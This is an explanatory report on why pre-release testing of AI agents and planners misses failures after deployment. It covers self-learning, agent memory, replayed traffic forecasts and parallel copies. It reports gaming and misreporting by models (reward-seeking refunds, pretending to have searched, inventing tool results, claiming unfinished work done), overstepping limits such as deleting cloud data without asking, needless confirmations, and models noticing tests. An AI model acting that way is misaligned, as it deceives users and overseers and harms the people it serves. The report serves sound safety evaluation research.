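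Newer figures for OpenAI's coding agent Codex estimate how long a person would need to do the work users request. According to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work*, 70.2 percent of individual users had requested at least one task worth more than an hour of human work by May 2026. The share who had requested more than eight hours' worth grew fastest, and Virtualization Review's *Codex study points to work's agentic AI future with some surprises* (2026) puts it at 25.6 percent. A model estimated these durations from a sample of users who let OpenAI train on their data. A user counts after one long request, so the figures are weak evidence of how long the typical task is.

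Always-on agents, such as OpenAI's dots, have no final step. According to Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026), they sleep most of the time, wake up when an event such as a scheduled task arrives, do some work, and save information for next time. Each run can be short, but a mistake in one can affect later ones. Cost also favors longer tasks. On one benchmark of long coding tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 cost 78 percent less per solved task than Opus 5, compared with 40 percent less on typical work.

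The danger of a long task depends partly on how many of its steps can't be undone. Anthropic sampled nearly a million actions by agents built on its models and found that 0.8 percent appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, though most of these were presumably correct. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that a single message to Claude Code sets off about 10 actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. If the same share of those actions were irreversible and they were spread evenly, a chain of 10 actions would include at least one about 8 percent of the time, and a chain of 100 about 55 percent of the time. Irreversible actions probably cluster in certain kinds of work, however, which would leave many long coding sessions with none.

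People can catch a bad step before the agent takes it, and a person appeared to be involved in some way in 73 percent of the sampled actions. But that share was 87 percent for the simplest tasks and 67 percent for the most complex. Anthropic attributes this partly to the difficulty of approving each step when a task has many.

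## What changes if the system keeps learning after release?

Always-on agents save information for their next run, so they gradually diverge from the system testers examined. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) write the changeable parts of an agent as θ = (model, memory, tools, workflow), where the workflow is the sequence of steps the agent follows. After a task with actions τ and feedback r, an update rule f replaces θ with f(θ, τ, r). A pre-deployment test covers θ₀, the parts as released. After n tasks, the system runs on θₙ, which depends on every task and all feedback since release.

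| What changes | What the pre-deployment run no longer covers |
|---|---|
| The planner, through new weights or a new search procedure | Which plans it proposes and picks, even with the same world model |
| The world model | Which plans are overrated, because the run found the errors of the old model |
| Stored memory | Which plans the same planner proposes for the same problem |
| Tools | Plans that use the new tools |

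### World models that change during a task

*AdaJEPA* (Wang, Bounou and colleagues, 2026) describes a world model that learns while the robot works. After each executed block of moves, the system compares its predictions for the last five blocks with what it observed and takes one gradient step to reduce the error. It changes only the final layers of the encoder and the predictor, plans again with the new weights, and restores the original ones before the next task. A task allows up to 20 planning steps, and only the first plan comes from the tested weights. Updating the weights nearly doubled the success rate when the robot had to push objects whose shapes were missing from the training data.

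Testers can still test such a system if they leave adaptation on during the run. Because the weights reset to the same values for each task, a whole task counts as one trial, and the rule of three applies to the number of tasks. But the encoder also changes during a task, so cost values from different moments aren't on the same scale. This is another reason to measure the object's final physical position.

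Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Test-Time Training Corrects in Latent World Models?*, examined which errors this kind of learning removes. At every replanning step they reset the simulator to the same state, executed nine different blocks of moves from it, and compared the predictions with the results. They split the error much as Min and colleagues did, writing the prediction for a block a as ẑ(a) = z⁺(a) + b + d(a), where z⁺(a) is the true result, b is the common offset and d(a) is the error specific to that block. The predicted distance to the goal g is then

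‖ẑ(a) − g‖ = ‖z⁺(a) + d(a) − (g − b)‖,

so the offset has the same effect as moving the goal to g − b. If the model places everything one unit too far to the right, the robot will stop one unit to the left of the goal.

On an unseen shape, AdaJEPA cut the squared size of the offset by 54 percent and that of the action-specific error by only 7 percent. These are the success rates with CEM:

| World model used for planning | Seen shape | Unseen shape |
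|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 48.7% | 24.7% |
| Adapted during the task (predictor only) | 82.7% | 47.3% |
| Frozen, plus only the common shift from the adapted model | 76.7% | 48.0% |
| Frozen, with an offset correction fitted during the task | 72.0% | 40.7% |
| Frozen, with the offset correction from the previous task | 45.3% | 16.0% |
| Trained on 100 earlier tasks, then frozen | 76.0% | 55.3% |
| The same, plus adaptation that resets after each task | 86.7% | 77.3% |

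Adding the common shift to the frozen model recovered 91 percent of the gain from adaptation, which limits how much adaptation can do against adversarial plans. Learning within a task seems to leave in place most errors about particular moves, such as a false gap in a wall. However, the nine blocks were ordinary moves rather than ones a planner had selected, so the figures could differ for the errors that a search finds.

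Carrying a correction over to the next task can hurt performance. Reusing the offset correction from the previous task made the planner do worse than using no correction. Over 150 tasks, a learner that Niu and colleagues never reset did 10 to 12 points worse than one they reset for each task. In mazes with unfamiliar layouts, however, never resetting helped, possibly because the same few layouts kept coming back. The order of tasks therefore matters for a system that carries its learning over, so a test on shuffled problems may not predict how well it does on a user's actual sequence.

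A system that learns from its own actions also gets no data about the actions it avoids. Mete, Kalathil and Kumar (2026) point out in *Adapt for Planning, Not just Prediction* that the model can fit its own experience well and still be wrong about the actions that would reach the goal, such as going through a door it wrongly predicts is shut. Their method, OpTTA, deliberately makes the model optimistic by adding the average predicted cost of the planner's candidates to the quantity each update minimizes. An optimistic plan either works or produces an observation that corrects the model. Across eight settings with altered images, objects or physics, OpTTA raised success by 13.5 points on average, compared with 6.9 for AdaJEPA's method.

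This trade-off is worthwhile as long as a failed attempt does little harm. But a robot that tries doors because its model's predictions are optimistic will also try some ledges, where it could fall. OpTTA can also widen the gap between predicted and true cost while making the robot more successful, so testers should judge such a system by its results. Adaptation does not always help, however. On the TwoRoom task with distorted images, AdaJEPA's method lowered success from 61.0 to 57.6 percent and OpTTA lowered it to 57.2 percent, and Mete and colleagues could not explain why.

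### Adaptation as repair

Learning after release can also remove errors that the test missed. The clearest evidence comes from *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, which trained a neural network called RP1 to plan in place of CEM. On the Cube task, the world model predicted that the cube would attach to the robot arm even when the grasp missed. To address this, the researchers used the loop described earlier to train the world model on the planner's failed attempts, then retrained the planner. The loop is a form of Dyna, an older method that alternates between acting, learning a model and planning with it.

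The paper's main measure rescales success so that a robot that does nothing scores 0 and a perfect one scores 100. The score rose from 83.4 to 88.6 with LeWorldModel and from 66.6 to 84.8 with a second world model, PLDM. False grasps became much rarer but did not disappear, and the paper does not establish when such exploitation returns. The researchers ran two rounds of the procedure, and for LeWorldModel they kept the first because it did better on validation problems. RP1 has to be retrained whenever its world model changes, so repairing the model also produces a new planner. CEM avoids this because it has no weights of its own.

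Repairing errors after release could greatly reduce failures. Suppose a world model has 100 separate errors, and each causes a failure in one decision out of a million. Over 100 million decisions, a frozen system would fail about 10,000 times. If the system permanently fixed each error after its first failure, it would fail about 100 times. If each fix introduces r new errors on average, the eventual total is 100(1 + r + r² + …) failures, which equals 100/(1 − r) when r is below 1. The total is 200 when r = 0.5 and grows without limit when r is 1 or more. Even if fixes introduce no new errors, somebody has to bear the first failure from each original error, which matters little in a simulator but can matter a great deal in use.

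Training a world model on the results of its planner's own plans does not always improve the planner. In *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025) studied a planner that improves its actions by following the world model's gradients. They ran its plans in a simulator and trained the model on the actual outcomes, but the planner did not improve. It did improve when they slightly altered the recorded training data, in whichever direction most increased the model's error, and trained the model on that. They attribute the difference to the gradients, which became smoother with the altered data but hardly changed with the planner's own plans.

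The new data also have to be correct. On the Wall task, fine-tuning on the faulty positions had barely helped. Tian and colleagues reduced CEM's adversarial rate from 52 to 5 percent using positions corrected in the simulator, and to 3 percent using positions read from the images. A deployed robot that records its position with the same faulty sensor would therefore keep learning the same mistake.

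### Same weights, different memory

A language-model agent can change its behavior while its weights stay frozen. After each task, it writes a short note about what worked. When a new task x arrives, the software retrieves the most relevant notes M(x) and adds them to the input, so the agent's output is y = π([x; M(x)]). Testers examined the same function π, but they never gave it this input.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, measured how such notes affect safety. They filled the memories of agents built on seven models with notes from only harmless web and household tasks. They then gave the agents harmful requests along with the three most relevant notes, and counted how many requests each agent carried out. On BrowserART, a set of harmful requests for agents that control a web browser, the share carried out rose from 37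 to 50 percent for GPT-4o and from 17 to 23 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. It rose for all seven models on all three benchmarks. Some increases were only about two points and could individually be due to chance, but it is hard to explain 21 increases out of 21 by chance.

Longer inputs alone can make language models less reliable, so Zhao and colleagues ran a control. They removed the notes and lengthened the agent's standing instructions with extra description until the input was as long as before. This experiment used five of the models and a memory that kept growing during use, which is why the figures differ slightly from those above:

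| Model | Harmful requests carried out, no notes | With notes | Longer instructions, no notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

The content of the notes therefore matters, and length explains little of the effect. It is less clear which content matters, because the padding was in the instructions, not where the notes had been, and described the agent's setting rather than past successes. Irrelevant notes in the same place would have been a closer comparison.

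Zhao and colleagues read the cases where adding notes turned a safe response into an unsafe one, to find out why. Most of the notes explained how to do something, and none explained when to stop. A note about lighting something may be fine for one household task and dangerous for another. In 18 to 39 percent of the household cases, depending on the model, the notes had mainly helped the agent format its output correctly, which let it finish a harmful task it would otherwise have failed. Some of the agent's apparent safety had been incompetence, and testers could not have distinguished the two by testing only the less capable system.

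Unsafe behavior rose early as the memory grew and did not return to its starting level. Retrieving more notes at a time made the behavior worse. When the memory also contained refusals of harmful requests, the agents became safer but completed fewer harmless tasks.

Shao and colleagues found a larger change in a coding agent. After three rounds of collecting lessons from ordinary programming problems, it refused 54.4 percent of requests for harmful code, down from 99.4 percent. In another experiment, they followed a customer service agent for 100 rounds and gave it ten test questions every ten rounds. Its safety was stable through the test at round 50, then collapsed at round 60. They found in the logs that the agent had granted an unreasonable refund during the preceding ten rounds and received a high rating, after which it treated refunds as the way to get good ratings.

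The follow-up in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) tested 11 newer models on 40 cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case gave the model a list of past actions with their feedback, then a new request. GPT-5.2 responded unsafely in none of the customer service cases without this memory and in all of them with it. Nine of the other models responded unsafely in 90 or 100 percent of those cases when given the memory. Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed at zero in all four fields, although it had become less safe in Zhao and colleagues' browser tests. Researchers designed the cases to tempt the agent, and each field had only about ten, so the results show how easily a bad memory can mislead an agent but not how often one forms in ordinary use.

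Telling the agent to be careful with its memories helps somewhat. Shao and colleagues instructed the coding agent to treat them only as references, and its refusal rate rose from 54.4 to 66.9 percent. In the follow-up, a warning reduced GPT-5.2's unsafe responses in sales from 100 percent to zero, but those in customer service stayed at 100 percent. Deleting the memory is more effective, according to *MemEvoBench* (2026), a benchmark for harmful changes in agents' memories, but it also removes anything useful the agent has learned.

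### What carries over to planners

These studies measure unsafe behavior in language agents, not errors in a world model. The refund agent may have predicted correctly that refunds bring high ratings. The problem was its goal, because it pursued ratings at the company's expense. The percentages therefore don't measure how often a planner with a memory would choose adversarial plans.

The point that plans can change while the weights stay fixed does carry over. A planner that starts its search from remembered successes will sample different candidates, and so may reach errors that it missed when its memory was empty. This can happen even if every stored plan worked, because a plan that was right in one room may lead the search to a false prediction in another. The refund case also suggests that one event can be enough to cause this. If several copies write to the same memory, the event may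 have happened to a different copy from the one that fails.

The tool experiments come closer to a faulty world model. Shao and colleagues gave agents a harmless task for which they could build a tool, such as unpacking an archive into a folder. A second, similar task contained a trap, such as an archive crafted to write files outside the folder. Across eight models, agents behaved unsafely in the second task 65.5 percent of the time on average. The figure was 24 to 56 percent in the follow-up, where the software retrieved tools by comparing the task with each tool's description. That description is a prediction of what the tool will do, and it was wrong for the crafted archive. Code from outside is riskier still, and agents in the follow-up adopted software with hidden malicious code 82 to 95 percent of the time. A warning reduced this to about 3 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini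 3 Pro but had almost no effect on some other models.

In these experiments, safety declined both when an agent's weights changed and when its workflow changed. Shao and colleagues tested two models every ten steps as the models trained themselves on tasks they had generated, and found that safety declined gradually. In another experiment, an optimizer rearranged a coding agent's workflow to score better on programming problems. The new workflow generated three answers and selected one, much like best-of-N sampling. The refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 36.3 to 5.6 percent, partly because the selection step favored the most detailed answer, which could also be the most harmful.

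### Retesting after an update

Even an update that clearly improves the world model's predictions needs a new test, because the planner may not benefit. When Tian and colleagues recalculated some internal statistics of the LeWorldModel version for TwoRoom, its error on held-out data fell from 0.066 to 0.012, but CEM's success rate went from 77 to 76 percent and its adversarial rate from 7 to 10 percent. Both changes in CEM's rates are small enough to be chance.

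Without further assumptions, the count of test plans without a failure restarts at zero after each update. Testing every update is impractical for a model that learns as fast as AdaJEPA. Testing 50 problems after each of 20 updates would take 1,000 test plans, for a task in which the robot executes about 20 blocks of moves. Testers can instead test the update rule by running many tasks with learning switched on. This works well if the system resets after each task. If it never resets, a single trial is a whole history of use. Three such histories without a failure would show, with 95 percent confidence, only that fewer than 63 percent of histories contain a failure, since (1 − 0.63)³ ≈ 0.05.

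Testing at regular intervals is a compromise between catching bad updates early and limiting the amount of testing. Suppose a bad update raises the failure rate from zero to p at a random moment, and testers run a round of m new problems after every k decisions. Each round catches the change with probability q = 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ. On average, the next round comes k/2 decisions after the update and testers need 1/q rounds to catch the change, so the bad system makes about k(1/q − 1/2) decisions before they do. With p = 1 percent, k = 1,000 and m = 50, this is about 2,000 decisions and 20 failures. With m = 300, it is about 550 decisions and 5 or 6 failures, but testing then takes 30 percent as many plans as deployment.

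Developers can avoid some retesting by comparing the old and updated systems' plans before executing any. If both systems pick the same plan for a test problem, the old result still holds. An update that changes the choice on 1 percent of 100,000 problems would need only 1,000 new executions. This assumes that the update did not use those problems for training and that the surroundings have not changed. It also requires a limited set of actions, because updating a planner with continuous moves will change nearly every plan slightly.

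Updating rarely may take the least work. In Niu and colleagues' experiments, a world model trained on 100 earlier tasks and then frozen gained about as much as one that adapted during every task, and combining the frozen model with adaptation that resets after each task worked best. Developers could test that combination like any other fixed system, once per hundred tasks. But the training tasks all involved the same shape as the test tasks, so the gain would probably be smaller for a robot whose work varies more.

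## What do new tasks and users bring that the test did not contain?

A planner starts each search from the current situation and scores candidate plans against the current goal. Changing either affects which errors in the world model the search can reach, even if the weights, search budget and planning horizon stay the same.

### One world model, two goals

For example, suppose a delivery robot works in a straight corridor that runs from position −20 to position 20. Each plan has 25 moves of up to one unit each. The world model is accurate except between 12 and 13, where it predicts solid floor but there is a pit. The predicted cost is again the squared distance to the goal.

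Testers start the robot at 0 and set the goal at −15, which the planner can reach with a predicted cost of 0. A plan that enters the pit uses more than 12 moves going right, which leaves fewer than 13 for coming back. It therefore ends to the right of −1, with a predicted cost of more than 14² = 196. The planner may score such plans, but it will not pick one if it finds any plan that ends farther left. Raising the number of candidates from 300 to a billion only makes the planner more certain to choose a good plan.

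After release, a user sends the robot to 15 instead. Every plan that avoids the pit ends at 12 or earlier and has a predicted cost of at least 9, but the model predicts that some plans across the pit will reach the goal exactly. A planner that searches well picks one of those and the robot falls in, so more search makes failure more certain here.

The starting position can rule out an error. If the robot starts at −20, it can get no farther than 5 in 25 moves, so no candidate plan touches the pit, whatever the goal or budget.

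Testers would find this error quickly if they varied the problems. With the start and the goal each chosen from the 41 whole-number positions, the direct route toward the goal enters the pit within 25 moves in 464 of the 1,681 combinations, or 28 percent. Ten combinations drawn at random would have a 96 percent chance of including at least one such route, while a million runs from 0 to −15 would never enter the pit. But real tasks differ in far more than two numbers, and testers have to guess which differences will matter.

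### Long chats with Bing

For a language model, the conversation so far is the starting situation and the user's request sets the goal. In February 2023, Microsoft opened a preview of its Bing search chatbot to selected users in 169 countries. A week later, Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* reported that the chatbot could become repetitive in sessions of 15 or more questions, and that users could provoke it into replies outside its intended tone. A few sessions had lasted two hours. Some people used the chat for social entertainment, which Microsoft had not fully anticipated.

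Microsoft then limited users to 5 turns per session and 50 per day. According to the company, only about 1 percent of conversations had 50 or more messages, so a test on typical conversations would have contained few long ones. In a later post, Microsoft wrote that internal testing would not typically find such long and intricate sessions.

Microsoft may have had earlier warnings, though. Engadget reported that public tests in India four months before had produced similarly odd results in long sessions. Popular Science's *Microsoft changes Bing chatbot restrictions after much AI-generated weirdness* also cites online records indicating that Microsoft knew of problems by November 2022. If these reports are right, an earlier test did contain the failure, and Microsoft released the chatbot more widely anyway.

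### Replaying real requests before release

Developers can avoid some of the guessing by reusing what people asked the previous version. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, did this at OpenAI with the company's GPT-5 series. The procedure has five steps:

1. Sample. The researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. They keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
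2. Regenerate. The new model writes the next reply.
3. Audit. An automated search goes through the new replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody is tracking yet.
4. Forecast. A grading model with fixed instructions labels each reply. The share of replies with a given misbehavior is the forecast of its rate after release.
5. Check. After release, the researchers apply the same graders to real conversations and compare the rates.

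The study used about 1.3 million conversations held between August 2025 and March 2026, about 700,000 from GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 from each of three earlier models. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehavior, from disallowed sexual content to false claims of having finished a task. These rates include misbehavior from any cause, not only wrong predictions, but the method would work for a planner too. Developers could save the starting situations and goals from use of the old version, run the new planner on each one in a simulator, and compare the failure rate with the one they observe after release.

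### How accurate the forecasts were

Here are six of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies:

| Misbehavior | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helping with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
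| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Calculator hacking means using the web browser tool as a calculator while pretending to have searched for something. It first appeared with GPT-5.1, and a retrospective audit of simulated replies would have found it before that model's release. It was forecast to nearly disappear with GPT-5.4, but it became three times as common as before, about 21 times the forecast rate.

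Typical errors were much smaller. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across the releases. Williams and colleagues also compared the forecasts with OpenAI's usual test, a set of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. In the 13 comparable cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 (92 percent), and the difficult prompts did so in 7 (54 percent).

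This comparison somewhat overstates the simulation's advantage. Three of the six wrong predictions from the difficult prompts concerned extremist content, where those prompts produced no failures from any model and so predicted no change. In the other ten cases, the simulation was right nine times and the difficult prompts seven. With small changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the difficult prompts in 16.

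Forecast and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, over 60 combinations of model and misbehavior. This overstates how accurate the forecasts were, because some kinds of misbehavior are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation calculated from the published rates is 0.88, and using GPT-5.2's rates as the forecast would have given 0.87.

Williams and colleagues compared the forecasts with the assumption that every rate stays the same and found no overall advantage (p = 0.66). The simulation was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, and in 8 of the 11 where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Developers care most about the categories with these larger changes, but an assumption of no change is bound to do badly there, and nobody can identify those categories before release.

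Williams and colleagues registered a set of forecasts before GPT-5.4's release, then improved the simulation and replaced the forecasts after the release but before looking at the outcomes. The original forecasts did not significantly outperform the difficult prompts or the assumption that rates would stay the same.

### Changed requests or an unfaithful test

A forecast can be wrong because people ask the new model for different things, or because the test environment differs from the real one. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4 in the simulator on requests that people had actually sent to GPT-5.4. Let F be the forecast from GPT-5.2's requests, S the simulated rate on GPT-5.4's own requests, and R the observed rate. Then

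F/R = (F/S) × (S/R).

F/S is the request error, because F and S share the same model and simulator and differ only in their requests. S/R is the environment error, because S and R share the same model and source of requests and differ only in their environment. The two errors can cancel, so a forecast can be exactly right by luck, for example if outdated requests halve it and the simulator doubles it.

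The largest errors came mainly from the environment. With a perfect simulator, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5, so outdated requests can explain only a small part of the error on calculator hacking. The environment must account for a factor of at least 8. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the live product, which they have since fixed.

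The forecasts also lost surprisingly little accuracy when they were based on much older requests. Williams and colleagues repeated them with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, and the forecasts were still right about which of two models was better 64 percent of the time. But individual forecasts could be far off. OpenAI reports in a companion post that 95 percent of the WildChat forecasts were within a factor of about 11 (1.04 orders of magnitude) of the real rate.

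For GPT-5.4, improving the simulator would have corrected the worst forecasts better than collecting newer requests. These results count against the idea that a model fails after release mainly because new users ask for new things. A planner's testers should probably check their simulator first too, by running a system already in use in the simulator and comparing its simulated failures with its real ones.

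But an overall failure rate can hide a severe problem with a small group of requests. Suppose 1 percent of requests after release are of a new kind and fail ten times as often as the rest. The overall rate rises by only 9 percent, which is too small to distinguish from the other errors in these forecasts. To raise the overall rate by a factor of 2.5, the new requests would have to fail about 150 times as often as the rest. The robot in the corridor could fall into the pit on every trip to 15, and the overall rate would hardly change if those trips were rare enough.

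Misbehavior rates can also drift while the model stays the same. The rate of the typical kind of misbehavior varied more from week to week within one model's deployment than from one model to the next. OpenAI adjusted the models' instructions during those weeks, so changing requests are only one possible cause. Williams and colleagues suggest using the most recent conversations rather than a long history.

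### What past requests leave out

Williams and colleagues used only ChatGPT conversations whose users allow OpenAI to use their data. They excluded business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, requests from other companies' software through OpenAI's API, and the coding agent Codex. We can therefore learn little from the main forecasts about long agent tasks, where a bad step can do more damage. The forecasts also cover only misbehavior common enough to appear in a sample, a limit OpenAI puts at about 1 in 200,000 messages. The next section covers rarer failures.

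The simulation also covers only one reply at a time. The earlier replies in each saved conversation came from the old model, so the test doesn't include situations that the new model would create for itself over several turns. Simulating more turns brought no clear improvement in preliminary experiments, but the omission could matter more for a robot. If the old planner always drove through the middle of a room, none of its saved situations start beside the wall. A new planner that drives along the wall would constantly have to plan from there, and a test of single plans from the saved starts would miss any failures there.

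Past requests can be a poor guide to how people will use a new product. People type short queries into a search engine, so replaying Bing's old queries to its chatbot would not have produced a two-hour conversation. OpenAI also warns that past traffic may not match how people use a more capable model or a new tool.

### Replaying the work of coding agents

Agents are harder to replay because their commands act on files, servers and websites that have changed since. Testers also can't safely connect an unreleased model to the live systems, because it could do the damage they are trying to predict. In a separate experiment with about 120,000 Codex tasks from OpenAI's own staff, Williams and colleagues instead had another language model invent the results of the agent's commands.

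They then showed a judge model one real continuation of a task and one simulated one, and asked it to pick the real one. At first, the judge chose the simulated one only 11.6 percent of the time. That rose to 49.5 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing, once the simulator had access to the original conversation, a copy of the code from the time, a database of past command results, and read-only versions of the network services. The original conversation is less useful when the new agent takes a very different path from the old one, so this kind of simulator may be least reliable for the new behavior that testers most want to see.

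OpenAI has since used the method on newer models. In the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would more often take actions that users would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Monitoring of actual staff use found increases of similar size. The match is encouraging, but some of the replayed tasks came from staff already using an early version of the same model, so the forecast was not based purely on older requests. OpenAI could not fairly check its ChatGPT forecasts for the previous model, GPT-5.5, because it had changed the simulation too much in the meantime.

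OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal Codex tasks with GPT-6 Astra, which took seriously objectionable actions in 34 of them, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI describes this as a signal about internal use rather than a direct measure of safety for outside customers, who use the agent differently. For example, OpenAI's engineers may give an agent clearer instructions or broader access to important systems than the average customer does.

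Astra's written reasoning also mentioned the possibility of a test in 9.6 percent of the simulated tasks, compared with 0.76 percent in the original traffic. Several models produced that traffic, so the two figures are not directly comparable. But the difference could mean that the replayed environment still contains cues that real work lacks.

### Moving an agent's instructions to a new setting

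An operator can also change the setting but keep the same instructions. In *When Do Prompt-Side Agent Playbooks Transfer?*, Lin, Sun and Zhang (2026) studied playbooks, short procedures that a language model writes based on an agent's past successes and failures. Developers add the playbook to the agent's instructions, where it influences what the agent tries first and when it stops.

One playbook came from an agent that answered research questions with a context window of 32,000 tokens, the amount of text the model can process at once. Lin and colleagues gave it to a different model, Qwen3-32B, with a window of 128,000 tokens. These are the results on the same questions with and without the playbook:

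| Behavior with the larger window | No playbook | With playbook |
|---|---|---|
| Searches per question | 5.9 | 15.7 |
| Tool calls per question, including searches | 10.4 | 24.7 |
| Runs that repeated an identical search | 17.3% | 39.3% |
| Runs that gave an answer within ten tool calls | 78% | 30% |

With the original window size, the same playbook changed this behavior much less, so the move to the larger window seems to have affected when the agent stopped. The agent searched much longer than it had where the playbook was tested, but the extra searching did not clearly improve its results. In the two tests with the larger window, success on a single attempt rose by 0 to 6 percentage points, while the share of questions solved in at least one of three attempts fell by 6 to 16 points.

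However, an outdated playbook does not fully explain the increase. When Lin and colleagues distilled a new playbook from runs in the new setting, tool calls rose further, to 36.1 per question, with no clear change in accuracy. Perhaps any such playbook makes this model search longer when it can. The experiment was small and mostly used a single playbook, so it is better evidence that moving to a new setting can change an agent's search than of how often this happens.

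Some playbooks helped when moved to another model, raising its success in simulated household tasks by up to 23.6 points. But one playbook that helped a small model began to hurt its performance when the researchers raised the model's sampling temperature from 0 to 0.3.

In customer service tasks, playbooks worked 1.7 points better on average in the field they came from than in other fields. One case, which Lin and colleagues chose as an illustration, is much like the corridor with a new goal. When an airline agent followed a complaint-handling procedure from a telephone support playbook, it issued a compensation certificate that the task did not call for, and its success on that task fell from 62 to 12 percent.

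Lin and colleagues recommend retesting a playbook in each new setting and measuring the resources it uses as well as its success, but a short trial may not be enough. In a pilot with the model Gemini 2.5 Pro, adding a playbook increased the average number of tool calls by only 0.26 in a small first trial, but by 4.86 on the held-out tasks, where the average more than quadrupled.

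## What do many copies running at once add?

An operator can also run many instances of a system at once. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* (2026) describes Claude agents searching DNA databases for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. About 950 agents worked in parallel for 21 hours and used some 210 million tokens, according to the Chinese news report *AI智能体自主发现未知酶系统* (Zhang, 2026). They narrowed nearly 200,000 enzymes to about 3,500 candidates and then to 20. One agent noticed regularly spaced repeats in the DNA beside an enzyme, which led to the discovery of a new enzyme system whose function is still unknown.

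The agents used an average of about 221,000 tokens each, less than a tenth of the 2.5 million-token limit AISI once set for a cyber task. Together they used more than twice the 100 million tokens AISI allowed in its longest attack scenarios. A tester who examined only one of these agents at its usual budget would have covered about a thousandth of the search.

Extra copies can affect failures in three ways. They make more attempts in total, which gives a rare error more chances to occur. The operator can compare their results and keep the best, which changes the kind of plan used. Copies can also share discoveries through common memory or code, so one copy's error can reach the rest.

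### Choosing the best result across copies

Suppose M copies of a planner work on the same problem. Each compares N candidate plans and picks the one with the lowest predicted cost, and the operator then uses the pick with the lowest predicted cost. That plan has the lowest predicted cost among all M × N candidates, because the best candidate overall must also be the best in its own copy. The group therefore acts like a single planner comparing M × N candidates, even though each copy stays within its tested budget.

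Whether the copies work on separate problems or the same one can change the failure rate a great deal. In the earlier example, a world model wrongly predicts a perfect result for one candidate in a million, and a planner draws 9,000 candidates at random. If 950 copies work on 950 different problems, eight or nine of them will pick a false plan, the same 0.9 percent rate as in a test of one copy. If all 950 work on one problem and the operator uses the best-scored plan, the copies still draw 8.55 million candidates in total, but the operator gets a false plan 99.98 percent of the time.

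With CEM the equivalence is only approximate, because each copy adapts its own sampling. But suppose each of M copies independently ends on a false plan with probability p, and false plans have lower predicted costs than real ones. The operator then uses a false plan with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴹ, which is 64 percent for 20 copies and p = 5 percent. The increase is smaller if the copies tend to fail on the same problems. A tester can measure the effect by running the whole group, including the final choice, and counting each group decision as one trial.

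### Repeated attempts with an imperfect checker

The operator can avoid relying on predicted costs by checking the results. Programmers do this with unit tests, which run a program on sample inputs and compare the outputs with the right answers. Copies can then keep trying until one passes. But wrong programs sometimes pass too, and *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) showed that this limits accuracy however many attempts the copies make.

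Let a be the chance that an attempt is right and ε the chance that a wrong attempt passes. If right attempts always pass, the share of passing attempts that are right is

a / (a + (1 − a)ε).

The number of attempts doesn't appear in this formula. If a and ε are both 1 percent, about half of the passing attempts are wrong, and adding copies only makes it more likely that something passes. In experiments on two programming benchmarks, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan found that weaker models also produced more false passes. When they penalized false passes, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

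More attempts can make the average result worse, because easy problems pass early and most of the extra attempts go to the hardest ones. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) puts the chance that a passing answer is wrong at (1 − a)ε/ρ, where a is the share of attempts that are correct, ε is the chance that the checker passes a wrong answer, and ρ is the share of all attempts that pass. If ε is 0.1 percent, this chance is about 0.9 percent for a problem where one attempt in 10 passes, and 50 percent where one in 500 does. When human experts rechecked passing answers to mathematics problems, they also found more errors where the model had needed more attempts. Language models used as judges underestimated how often the checker had been wrong.

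Checking the same answer repeatedly may not help much if the checker makes the same mistake each time. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) therefore accounts for the correlation between repeated checks when dividing compute between generating answers and checking them. Similarly, if a simulator that screens plans for a robot is wrong about a plan, running the plan in it again will usually give the same wrong result.

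### Copies that fail together

Identical copies have the same weights, so they tend to find the same problems difficult. This makes extra copies less useful for testing. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, measured the effect with a standard formula from survey statistics. Suppose testers make n attempts at each problem, every outcome has variance v, and any two outcomes on the same problem have correlation ρ. The variance of the average of those n outcomes is

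(nv + n(n − 1)ρv) / n² = v(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n.

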